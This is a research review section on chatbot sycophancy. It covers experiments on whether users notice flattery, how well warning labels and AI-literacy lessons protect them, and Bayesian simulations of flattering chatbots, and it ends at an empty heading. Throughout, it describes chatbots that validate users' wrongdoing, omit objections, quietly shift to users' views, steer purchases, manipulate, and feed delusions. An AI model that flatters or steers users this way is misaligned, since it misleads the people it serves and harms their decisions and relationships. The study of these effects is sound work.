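The Reddit cues are mostly about tone. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested tone separately from agreement. They had 224 people in the United States discuss driverless cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. Every chatbot first set out both sides, then asked for the person's opinion. Two kept giving both sides, while the other two shifted to the person's view and played down everything against it. In each pair, one chatbot praised the person and the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

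Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity by saying whether it had seemed artificial, insincere or as if it was pretending in order to please its users. Higher scores mean that it seemed more genuine, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Kept giving both sides | Shifted to the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Shifting from a balanced position to people's own view made the chatbot seem less genuine when it praised them, but more genuine when its tone was neutral. The neutral chatbot that shifted had the highest score of the four.

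In University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun said that people can "often recognize excessive flattery" but that quiet changes of opinion are much harder to detect. The scores support a slightly narrower conclusion, that people grew suspicious when praise and agreement came together. Praise alone didn't make the chatbot seem fake, since the version that praised people and still gave both sides scored 4.03. People also hardly noticed the praise itself, rating the praising chatbots 4.97 for warmth, friendliness and compliments, compared with 4.81 for the neutral ones.

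The differences in authenticity are also small, at about half a point or less, and Sun and Wang did not ask people to identify sycophancy. Authenticity is a judgement about sincerity, and someone could notice that the chatbot had changed its position but think a good argument had persuaded it. People gave the shifting chatbots higher scores for adapting to their views (4.58 compared with 4.01), so at least some had noticed. The experiment does show that a chatbot can change its position in a neutral tone without seeming insincere.

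One reason may be that people examine disagreement more closely than agreement. Sun and Wang measured reactance, the irritation and fault-finding people show when they feel pushed. It averaged 2.75 with chatbots that kept giving both sides and 2.09 with those that came to agree with the user. So users found more fault with the balanced chatbots, though the same scrutiny might have exposed the agreeable ones. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, one student insisted that a program was not overfitting, ignored the corrective chatbot's correct explanation that it was, and later rated the chatbot as less reliable because of that explanation.

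Sycophancy by omission is probably the hardest kind to notice. Cheng and colleagues compared replies about personal quarrels and found that sycophantic ones were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Such a reply may contain no superlatives or false statements. To notice the problem, the user has to think of the missing perspective, which someone in the middle of a quarrel may be especially unlikely to do.

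### Flattery that only outsiders see

Sycophancy blindness is the failure to notice sycophancy in one's own conversation when outside readers of the same transcript can see it. Because both groups read the same words, if users see less flattery than outside readers do, the difference must come from who is reading.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by the psychologist Steve Rathje and colleagues, in which people discussed political issues with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. Participants thought the agreeing chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeing one was highly biased, and Rathje and colleagues concluded that people show "blindness to sycophantic AI". Cheng and colleagues similarly found that people thought affirming and disapproving chatbots equally objective. Both studies asked only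 the users, so neither shows that a stranger would have judged the same conversation better, particularly a stranger with the same politics.

Outside readers can also be wrong. Someone who reads that a chatbot called a poem remarkable may assume it was flattering the poet, when the poem was in fact remarkable. Outsiders may also not know what the user said in earlier conversations. If they see more sycophancy than users do, their cynicism could explain some of the difference, so researchers also need an independent judgement of what a fair answer would have been.

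People may fail to notice flattery because of the third-person effect, a term the sociologist W. Phillips Davison introduced in 1983 for people's tendency to think that the media influence others more than themselves. Applied to chatbots, it would mean that people expect flattery to work on other users and don't look for it in their own conversations. For example, a user might recognise a sales technique when a chatbot tells a stranger that they have a rare gift for business, but feel that their talent has finally been noticed when it tells them the same thing.

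Davison's effect isn't an exact fit, because it concerns who is influenced, not who can recognise an attempt to influence them. Simpler explanations could also account for much of the gap. One is confirmation bias, which can let sycophancy go undetected, according to *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026).

Attention also matters. A student in Bo and colleagues' experiment said they had been so immersed in the task that the two chatbots seemed the same. An outside reader, with no program to fix, can give the chatbot's manner their full attention.

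### Whether literacy, expertise or practice helps

Few researchers have compared how well people with different levels of knowledge detect flattery or steering. Sun and Wang asked participants how familiar they were with language models, but only to control for familiarity in their other results. They did not test whether more familiar participants were better at noticing a change of position.

Many people can miss subtle steering. In an experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues with politically slanted models, only 54% detected the bias.

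Practice improves a related skill, telling AI-written text from human writing. In 2025, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer had people read 300 articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Those who often used language models for writing were very good at this, even without training. The majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. They relied partly on words that AI models overuse and partly on broader qualities such as formality and originality.

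Frequent users' ability to recognise AI-written text doesn't show that they can tell when a chatbot is flattering them, because the two tasks have little in common. People talking to a chatbot already know that an AI is writing. They need to know whether its answer is fair, and an honest answer and a slanted one from the same model may have the same vocabulary and rhythm. To tell them apart, users have to know something about the subject, or at least notice that the chatbot's position changed after they gave their opinion. Frequent users may well learn to recognise a model's stock compliments, as the Reddit users did, but that skill wouldn't help them notice that a café plan leaves out rent.

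AI literacy could even make people overconfident. Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems with an AI's help and then estimate how many they had got right. On average, people overestimated their scores by about four. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. If the same is true of flattery, people who are more confident that they can spot it may be less likely to check for it.

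That remains a guess, because judging one's own score is different from judging a chatbot's sincerity. The participants also rated their own AI literacy, and such ratings correlate only weakly with what people know about AI. The result may therefore show that people who are confident about AI are also confident about their test scores, which would be weak evidence about the effect of real knowledge.

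### A study that would settle it

A better experiment would measure knowledge properly and separate it from the reader's position. Researchers could recruit people who have run cafés and people who haven't, with frequent and infrequent chatbot users in both groups, and test everyone's AI literacy instead of using a questionnaire. Each person would show a chatbot their own business plan. Researchers would randomly assign the chatbot to assess the plan fairly, praise it lavishly, agree in a measured tone while leaving out the main objection, or steer the person towards a particular supplier.

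Afterwards, the researchers would ask an open question about what the person had noticed before asking about flattery or steering, since mentioning either might prompt suspicion. Each participant would also read a stranger's conversation and answer the same questions about it. Independent accountants would see only the plans and list what a fair assessment should have said.

The fair conversations are essential, because they show how often people raise false alarms. Psychologists commonly combine the two kinds of answer in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

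d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ = z(H) − z(F) shows how well a person tells flattering conversations from fair ones. H is the share of flattering conversations they correctly flag, F is the share of fair ones they wrongly flag, and z converts each share into a position on the normal bell curve. Suppose frequent users flag 80% of the flattering conversations and 60% of the fair ones, while infrequent users flag 60% and 20%. The frequent users catch more flattery, but only because they are more suspicious overall. The infrequent users are better at telling flattery from fair comment, with a d′ of about 1.1 compared with about 0.6 for the frequent users.

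The experiment would need far more than 24 people. If 29% of novices notice sycophancy, as in Bo and colleagues' experiment, and 50% of experts do, researchers would need about 84 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more people to compare frequent and infrequent users within each group, or one kind of flattery with another.

If café owners spotted flattery better than novices even when discussing their own plans, that would be a good reason to give experts more say in judging chatbots' answers. If both groups spotted flattery in strangers' conversations but missed it in their own, recruiting raters with more expertise would help less than showing raters other people's conversations.

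## Does knowing about flattery and persuasion protect people?

Warnings and short lessons have made people harder for chatbots to persuade, but warnings about flattery have mostly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot without much changing its influence on them. These findings, nearly all from 2026, conflict less than they seem to, because the chatbots behaved differently in the two sets of experiments and the effects were small in both.

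### What earlier research would predict

Consumer research gives a reason to expect warnings to work. Persuasion knowledge theory, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced in 1994, holds that people become more resistant to persuasion when they recognise that someone is attempting it. For example, a shopper who learns that a helpful stranger earns commission on every sofa will be less swayed by the stranger's praise of one. Orchinik and Rand (2026) drew on this theory for the warning they tested in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*.

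Research on flattery between people is less encouraging. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* cites Chan and Sengupta's 2010 paper, *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, as evidence that flattery still influences people's behaviour after they have recognised it as insincere. Chan and Sengupta's subtitle mentions "dual attitudes", the idea that a person's considered opinion and gut reaction can disagree. For example, a customer may dismiss a shop assistant's compliment as a sales trick and still leave liking the shop more. The studies of computer-generated flattery that Du and colleagues reviewed found much the same.

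### Warning people about flattery

Lujain Ibrahim, Myra Cheng and colleagues carried out the warning-label experiment. Their 2,610 participants had all been through a dispute of a certain kind, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business. Each discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and had instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout:

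- a bare disclosure, "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a flattery warning, which said that the chatbot may agree with users and validate them even when they are wrong
- the same warning with an added statement that this harms people's relationships and wellbeing

The bare disclosure had no detectable effect on any measure, although recent legislative proposals have focused on this kind of label. But the two warnings changed how people saw the chatbot. The table shows the differences from people who saw no label, in standard deviations. A fall of 0.18 would move an average participant down to about the 43rd percentile.

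| | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The changes in trust, objectivity and likelihood of returning were all statistically significant, but none of the changes in belief or willingness to repair were significant. People also felt just as understood and cared for with a warning as without one. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings "may offer a false sense of protection".

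The evidence for that conclusion is good for willingness to repair the conflict but weaker for belief in being right. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect that mattered. For the longer warning, the results ruled out any increase above 0.09 in willingness to repair, so it almost certainly made no useful difference to that. But either warning could have reduced people's belief that they were right by as much as 0.19 or 0.20. The best estimates of that reduction, 0.08 and 0.09, just missed statistical significance, while the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity was significant. The effects are so close in size that it would be a mistake to read much into that difference.

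Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that didn't flatter, so there is no way to work out what share of the flattery's effect the warnings removed.

Ye, Kraut and Rathje found a wider gap when they tested six interventions on 3,982 people. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.23 standard deviations, but attitude change fell by only 0.04. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots produced in political discussions.

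### Warning people about persuasion

Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans talk to chatbots instructed to change their political views. In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of fifteen questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. The chatbot argued against each person's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the 100-point scale.

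Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may stress one side of an issue. In the Grok experiment, another group also learned which side their chatbot would take. The general warning reduced the change in people's views by 3.23 points, and the specific one by only slightly more, 3.50 points.

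In their main analysis, Orchinik and Rand report that the warnings cut persuasion by 48.1% across both experiments. They also report an average reduction of 2.06 points, which is only about a quarter of the 8.42 points that people without a warning moved on average.

The two figures can differ this much because views moved much further on some topics than on others. Suppose that, without a warning, people's views shift by 4 points on housing and 12 points on family ties, and that a warning halves both shifts. The simple average of the shifts without a warning is 8 points, and the warning reduces them by 2 and 6 points. If the housing experiment is larger and gets most of the weight in the average reduction, that average could be only slightly above 2 points. The warning would then appear to remove about a quarter of the persuasion, even though it removed half on each topic.

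Any percentage based on the 8.42 points is also unreliable. The plausible range runs from 0.50 to 16.34, and some of the change may not have been persuasion. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and these chatbots always pushed people with strong views towards the middle. The tendency to give milder answers affects warned and unwarned people alike, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the warning helped.

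Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points out of 100 among people who saw a persuasion warning, which could easily be chance. So that warning made people more resistant without noticeably reducing their trust. The flattery warning did reduce trust, but it didn't noticeably increase resistance. The two trust results are not quite comparable, because Orchinik and Rand asked about AI in general, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues asked about the chatbot people had just used, and a person can distrust one chatbot without distrusting others.

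### Teaching people how a model learns

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate good answers, and choose between two responses to earn a reward. They also see examples of manipulation and produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

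Of the 274 participants, 141 took the tutorial and 133 watched a video about the history of AI. Each then used one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no stated purpose, and one helped with a hotel booking and labelled certain hotels "Featured".

The odds that a chatbot would succeed were 42% lower among people who had taken the tutorial. The chatbot with no stated purpose got money from 32.4% of the people who had watched the video, and cutting the odds by 42% would lower that share to about 22%, which is about a third fewer people. The estimate is rough, and the plausible range for the reduction in odds is 4% to 65%. Participants knew that no real money would leave their accounts.

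People who took the tutorial rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. But those ratings did not predict who resisted the chatbots, and neither did trust in AI or the experience and expertise with AI that people reported beforehand. People with more experience of persuasion gave in more often.

It is therefore unclear why the tutorial helped. Self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge of AI, so people may have learned something useful that the questionnaire missed. The benefit may have come from the examples of manipulation, in which case the tutorial is closer to Orchinik and Rand's warning than to a general education in AI. Or an interactive game may simply have left people more alert than a video did. Fan and colleagues say future work could use a more closely matched comparison.

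The tutorial made people less likely to give to the charity as well as to the chatbot with no good cause. The amounts given showed some signs that it helped people tell the two apart. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity on average ($71.81 compared with $62.54) and less to the other chatbot ($43.18 compared with $60.82). But few people paid, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

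A user who learned to discount everything a chatbot said would avoid its flattery but also lose its good advice and any moderating influence it had on their choices. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary model, although sycophantic, moved people away from their initial leanings on average, and more so if they used AI often. Of the experts surveyed beforehand, 82.3% had expected the model to make people's choices more extreme.

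### An earlier result on noticing bias

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, an earlier study, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) examined whether people were any safer if they noticed a political slant themselves, rather than learning about it beforehand from a warning or lesson. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. Participants asked it about obscure political topics and consulted it while dividing a city's spare funds among four services. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5.

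Fisher and colleagues found no sign that the slanted models had less influence on the 54% of their users who recognised the slant than on those who didn't, but they warn that the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. People also answered the question about bias after the conversation. The most heavily slanted conversations may have been both the easiest to recognise and the most persuasive, which could hide some protection from recognising the slant.

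People who said they knew more about AI than the general population seemed slightly less affected. The difference was clear in only one of twelve comparisons, with weaker signs in two others. The comparisons covered two kinds of topic and four budget lines for each of two parties, and about one of the twelve would pass the weaker of the researchers' two thresholds by chance. The evidence is also limited because people rated their own knowledge. The result is a reason to run better experiments, as Fisher and colleagues say, but it does not show that AI literacy protects anyone.

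### Why warnings might work against persuasion but not flattery

The most obvious difference between the experiments is that Orchinik and Rand's chatbots usually argued against the user, while Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot agreed. People who know that a chatbot has instructions to change their mind can discount its arguments and keep their original opinion, but people who know that a chatbot flatters have to doubt an opinion they already held. If a chatbot had tried to talk the delighted café planner out of the café, a warning would have helped them keep believing in the plan. When the chatbot praised the plan, the planner would have needed a reason to stop believing in it, which a warning label doesn't provide.

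Experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggest how a warning might help against persuasion. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a partner who took the opposite side. A language model wrote all the partner's replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person, while others knew it was an AI. Those who knew argued less and were persuaded more.

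Many of Tomaino's participants thought an AI's position was fixed, so there was little point in trying to change it. That is roughly true of a chatbot instructed to defend one side, so a fairly accurate belief about AI made people easier to persuade. A warning such as Orchinik and Rand's may work by giving people a reason to argue back even if the chatbot's position will never change. It could hardly work this way when the chatbot agrees with them, because they would have nothing to argue against.

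Ibrahim and colleagues instead emphasise that misinformation concerns something in the world, whereas sycophancy concerns how users see themselves. People probably find it easier to give up a belief about zoning than the belief that they treated a friend fairly. But this can't be the whole explanation if Marvel and Ju are right that labels also fail against sycophancy in political discussions. Their result fits better with the idea that agreement is harder to resist than opposition, whatever the subject.

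Another possibility is that a warning can make users distrust a chatbot's advice without helping them think of what it omitted. Ibrahim and colleagues told their chatbot not to suggest any action or message unless the user asked about one, so even users who distrusted what it wrote would have had to think of apologising themselves. This could be why willingness to repair the conflict barely changed. In the political experiments, by contrast, people who started with a clear opinion already had some idea of the side opposing the chatbot's.

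Leaving things out can also influence political opinions. In Fisher and colleagues' budget task, the slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as security and defence or economics. PsyPost reports a similar result from the third of Rathje and colleagues' experiments on agreeing and disagreeing chatbots. People's attitudes became more extreme and more certain mainly because of the one-sided choice of facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A label that warns of validation may therefore draw attention to the behaviour that does less to change people's minds.

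Ibrahim and colleagues suggest almost the opposite for personal conflicts, where people may be influenced by feeling understood and cared for. Their labels did not change those feelings. Both accounts could be right, since someone who has quarrelled with a sister probably wants comfort more than someone discussing housing policy does.

They also suggest that people may not apply a general warning to themselves because of the third-person effect. A warning may even make users wrongly believe they understand the system, which can make them rely on it more. Puppart and Aru found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce reliance on wrong answers from ChatGPT.

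### How far apart the results really are

Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers report their results. "Roughly one-half" is a share of the chatbot's influence, while 0.08 standard deviations is relative to the variation between people, so the first sounds large and the second negligible.

The warning in Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment reduced persuasion by 1.81 points. On the second scale, that is about 0.15 standard deviations of the variation left after allowing for people's starting views. It would be smaller measured against the full range of opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues' results are consistent with an effect of that size on people's belief that they were right, but they rule out the longer warning having an effect that large on willingness to repair a conflict.

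The housing experiment could detect such a small effect partly because people gave their views both before and after the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants only after the conversation whether they thought they were in the right. Answers to that question vary widely for reasons unrelated to chatbots, such as what people actually did, which makes a small effect of a warning hard to detect.

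Warnings about persuasion don't always work, either. Fan and colleagues cite experiments in which messages still influenced people despite being labelled as AI-written or possibly biased. The evidence so far suggests that a warning can help somewhat when people hold a view opposed to the message, and that it helps less, if at all, when the AI agrees with them.

### What a perfect reasoner could do with a warning

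The simulations by Chandra and colleagues show what a perfect reasoner could do with a warning. As before, the user is choosing between a true claim and a false one, the chatbot flatters with probability π, and its honest evidence points to the truth three times in five. It therefore confirms the user's opinion with these probabilities:

P(confirmed | user is right) = π + (1 − π) × 3/5

P(confirmed | user is wrong) = π + (1 − π) × 2/5

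A confirmation should multiply the odds that the user is right by the first probability divided by the second. If π is 1, the chatbot confirms everything, so this ratio is 1 and the confirmation is worthless. The table shows how sure a user who starts at even odds should be after ten confirmations in a row.

| Share of replies the user thinks are flattery | Factor for each confirmation | Confidence after ten |
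|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 98% |
| 20% | 1.31 | 94% |
| 50% | 1.14 | 79% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 50% |

In the simulations, the naive user always reasons as in the top row, whatever the chatbot is doing. The informed user knows both formulas but not the value of π. They start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then revise their estimate of π and their opinion of the claim together after each reply.

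On average, knowing about flattery protects users well. If a chatbot flatters a lot, informed users realise this over time, ignore most of what it says, and stay close to 50% confident that the claim is true. They learn less than they would from an honest chatbot, but they don't usually end up believing something false. If the chatbot flatters only occasionally, they realise that too and gradually learn the truth from its honest replies.

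Some informed users still go wrong because moderate flattery can look exactly like honesty. If a user favours a false claim, the chatbot flatters them in a third of its replies, and its other replies confirm the claim 2/5 of the time, then it will confirm the claim 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/5 = 60% of the time. An honest chatbot would also confirm a true claim 60% of the time. A user who always voices the same opinion could have a thousand such conversations without finding out whether they are right and the chatbot is honest, or they are wrong and it is flattering them.

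The user can tell the honest chatbot from the flattering one by voicing the other opinion, which the honest one would confirm 40% of the time and the flattering one 73%. This is the same test as asking a question in several fresh conversations and changing only the opinion. But the simulated user voices each opinion in proportion to how much they believe it, so they try the other opinion less often as they become surer of their own.

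Contradictions can also mislead an informed user. In the model, a flattering reply never contradicts the user, so the user rightly treats any contradiction as honest evidence and gives it full weight. But honest evidence supports the false claim two times in five. If a user voices the true claim early on and the chatbot happens to contradict it several times, the user becomes much less confident in that claim. The chatbot also seems more honest, so the user gives its later flattery more weight. A human flatterer who occasionally disagrees gains credibility in much the same way.

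This explains why the risk to informed users is above normal when the chatbot flatters in 10% to 50% of its replies, and declines once that rate reaches about 60%. A chatbot that flatters in 80% of its replies confirms a mistaken user 88% of the time, whereas an honest one would confirm even a correct user only 60% of the time, so informed users soon become suspicious.

A chatbot that must tell the truth never reveals its flattery this way. It looks at two pieces of evidence and, when trying to flatter, mentions one that supports the user if either does. At least one of the two supports a mistaken user 64% of the time. So even if this chatbot tries to flatter in every reply, it still contradicts the mistaken user 36% of the time and looks almost as honest as an impartial one. Chandra and colleagues found that it misled informed users more often than the chatbot that invents evidence, and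 that the risk kept rising as it flattered more.

In another simulation, a chatbot made up evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It misled naive users less often than the flattering one at every level. It also misled informed users less often, except when it invented most of its replies, because random errors leave no pattern for the user to notice. So inaccuracy causes some of the harm, but following the user's opinion makes it worse.

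### How much the model tells us about people

In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy removes most of the danger, leaving much less risk than the paper's title might suggest. Bayesian reasoning guarantees that someone who starts at even odds and interprets the evidence correctly will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in no more than about one conversation in a hundred, on average over the rates of flattery they thought possible. The naive user does so in half of all conversations when π is 1, because they are wrong about how the chatbot works.

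Real users can't count on that much protection, because the model's informed user knows exactly how reliable the evidence is, remembers every reply, and understands the rule by which the chatbot flatters. The model also assumes that a chatbot flatters at the same rate throughout, but actual chatbots don't. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised people far more on moral questions than on chemistry. A user who had checked such a chatbot on chemistry might reasonably but wrongly conclude that its moral advice was honest.

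Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how robust people could be, which is doubtful because a person who never changes their mind will never adopt a new delusion, however badly they reason. Bayesian reasoning is the best way to learn from a source, but sometimes it is safest not to learn from that source at all.

The model also leaves out motives, and some people who recognise flattery don't want to resist it. Chandra and colleagues cite interviews in which some users grew more sceptical when they noticed a chatbot's sycophancy, while others accepted it. One said it was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The paper also describes two men who each developed a delusion over long conversations with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical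 discovery. Transcripts show that both men eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering them but carried on.

Chandra and colleagues quote an estimate that leading models are sycophantic in 50% to 70% of replies. An ideal user who knew that chatbots can be sycophantic would detect it fairly easily at most rates in that range. In a study by Bo and colleagues, only 7 of 24 students noticed the sycophancy of a chatbot deliberately made more sycophantic than most, which suggests that knowledge could help ordinary users much more than it does now. Better teaching might therefore help, particularly if it gave people a test to carry out, which a label saying only that chatbots may flatter does not provide.

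### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could find out why the results differ by testing both kinds of chatbot in one experiment. They would randomly assign people to discuss either a personal quarrel or a political question with a chatbot that agreed with them, argued against them or described both sides fairly. Some people would get no preparation, some would get a warning, and some would get practice in voicing the opposite opinion to see whether the chatbot's answer changed.

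If warnings helped only against opposing chatbots, on both politics and quarrels, the direction of the argument would explain the result. If they helped with politics but not with quarrels, whichever side the chatbot took, the explanation would be how people protect their view of themselves. The fair chatbot would show whether warnings also make people ignore good advice, and would provide the baseline that Ibrahim and colleagues lacked.

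The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. To show that a warning works 0.1 standard deviations better against persuasion than against flattery, it would need about 3,140 people in each of four groups, or more than 12,500 in total. Asking people for their views beforehand as well could roughly halve these numbers if the earlier and later answers correlated at about 0.7.

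Simulated participants would be much cheaper than people, but they are a poor substitute. OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57% when one model tried to get money out of another, compared with the 32.4% that Fan and colleagues found among people who had watched the video.

Researchers should also record what people go on to do, because it may differ from their questionnaire answers. Someone may say they ought to apologise but never do it, or insist they were right but contact the other person the next day. A follow-up a few weeks later would show whether they had made contact, and whether they remembered the warning the next time a chatbot took their side.

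## Which users are harmed most?

A chatbot can harm some users more than others in three ways. Some people may be more easily swayed by the same answer, get worse answers, or lose more from the same mistake. The delighted café planner, for example, may be unusually trusting, may have received worse advice than someone who pasted in a better plan would have, or may have had no savings when they gave up their salary.

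These differences multiply, because the harm a user can expect from a chatbot is roughly:

expected harm = chance of a bad answer × chance of acting on it × cost of acting on it

The harm to a group of users depends on how often they get bad answers, how far those answers sway them, and how much damage results. These factors multiply, so if each is twice as high for one group as for everyone else, that group suffers eight times as much harm, but a study of any one factor would show only a twofold difference. Most experiments on flattery measure how far it sways people, and reveal little about who gets the bad answers or how much damage they do.

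### How evenly flattery sways people

The best evidence that flattery sways ordinary adults comes from Cheng and colleagues. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts about quarrels in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with about 800 people each. In two of them, people imagined being the poster in one of four such quarrels and read a reply. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers randomly gave some people replies that took their side and the rest replies that disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower the people whose side was taken scored than the rest, on scales from 1 to 7.

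| | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone also varied | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, supposed author also varied | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants were also more likely to apologise or admit fault in their letters to the other person after a disapproving reply (about 75%) than after an affirming one (50%). Nobody got a neutral reply, so part of each difference may come from disapproval making people humbler. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

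The researchers also recorded each person's age, gender, race, personality, attitude to AI and use of AI. They measured knowledge of AI by counting the AI models each person had heard of. Allowing for these traits barely changed the effect of flattery, and hardly any of them made it stronger or weaker. In one experiment, flattery did more to convince people they were right if they had a positive attitude to AI. In another, it had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. But people rated the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply, so they may have called it objective because it had already convinced them.

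Experiments of this size could easily miss a small group of very susceptible people. Judging by the live experiment's margin of error, if the sample were split into equal halves, flattery would have to move one half about 0.6 points further than the other for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a group making up 5% of the sample, or about 40 people, the difference would have to be about 1.5 points, which is larger than the average effect of about 1 point. If 2% of users were especially vulnerable, as in a simulation by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, the sample of 800 would include only about 16 of them.

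### People whom online panels leave out

The susceptible people may not have been in the sample. Cheng and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays adults to take part in research. All the participants lived in the United States and spoke fluent English, and their average age was 38. For the live experiment, the researchers turned away 881 of 1,713 recruits, nearly all because they had not had a quarrel similar enough to the kinds the researchers had chosen. Those kinds were fairly minor, to avoid distressing anyone.

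Children can't join such a panel. Someone in the middle of a manic episode is unlikely to complete a 20-minute survey and pass its attention check. People who avoid computers are also missing, and they may be the least prepared when a chatbot appears on their phone or their bank's website. Random assignment rules out most other explanations, so the experiments are good evidence that flattery affects adults who aren't in any obvious trouble, but they can't show whether it affects a lonely fifteen-year-old much more.

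A more representative sample only partly solves this problem. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes an experiment with 1,364 people recruited to match the US census. Most of them discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used a neutral one, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

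An average drop in satisfaction of 0.19 points could mean that nearly everyone became very slightly less satisfied, or that one person in twenty became almost four points less satisfied and nobody else changed. The second possibility would be far more serious, but a developer looking only at the average could not tell which had happened. A sample can also match the census on age and sex and still contain very few people in crisis.

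### Age, education, country and attitudes to AI

Studies of persuasion provide some evidence about who is more susceptible, but their findings are mostly inconsistent. *When AI Persuades* (2026) measured how much people trusted an AI when it gave misleading explanations. Trust fell more among older people than among younger ones, which suggests that older people were harder to fool. It also fell by 0.51 points among people with doctoral or professional degrees, compared with 0.19 among those with less formal education or some college.

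The 0.32-point gap between the two education groups could easily have arisen by chance, because its margin of error, estimated from the published significance levels, is about 0.5 points. The age result is more interesting because it goes against the common view that older users are gullible. But an older person who is wary of AI explanations may still be taken in by a friendly chatbot that remembers their grandchildren's names.

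Self-rated AI literacy doesn't reliably predict who is swayed either. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Verberne (2026) had 407 people make decisions in an unfamiliar, fictional setting while an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations. People who rated their own AI literacy higher relied on the assistant more, although they didn't trust it more. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, self-rated literacy made no difference to who gave in, but in Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people who rated themselves higher resisted slightly more. Frequent users tend to rate themselves as more literate, so Verberne's result may reflect a habit of leaving decisions to chatbots.

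Country seems to matter more, though the reason is unclear. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants talked to the model, which tried to steer them on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. The others read cards that argued for one side. Results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, for example, people in India were more likely to commit to an action, such as signing a petition, but less likely to become surer of their original view.

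These comparisons combined people who had talked to the model with people who had only read the cards. The differences may therefore reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a small bonus, whether or not they have talked to the model. The policies, investment funds and payments also varied by country. Testing whether the model itself had more influence in India would require comparing its advantage over the cards in each country.

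The model's advantage over the cards also varied by subject, and was largest for investments and smallest for supplements. If that holds outside the experiment, someone asking where to put their pension may be at more risk of manipulation than someone asking about sleeping tablets. However, the supplement cards were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to do better.

Akbulut and colleagues also cite large experiments on political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and others, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. These found that tailoring messages to the individual made only a small difference. Similar arguments may therefore work on most people, but they could still work far better on some than on others.

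### Who gets worse answers

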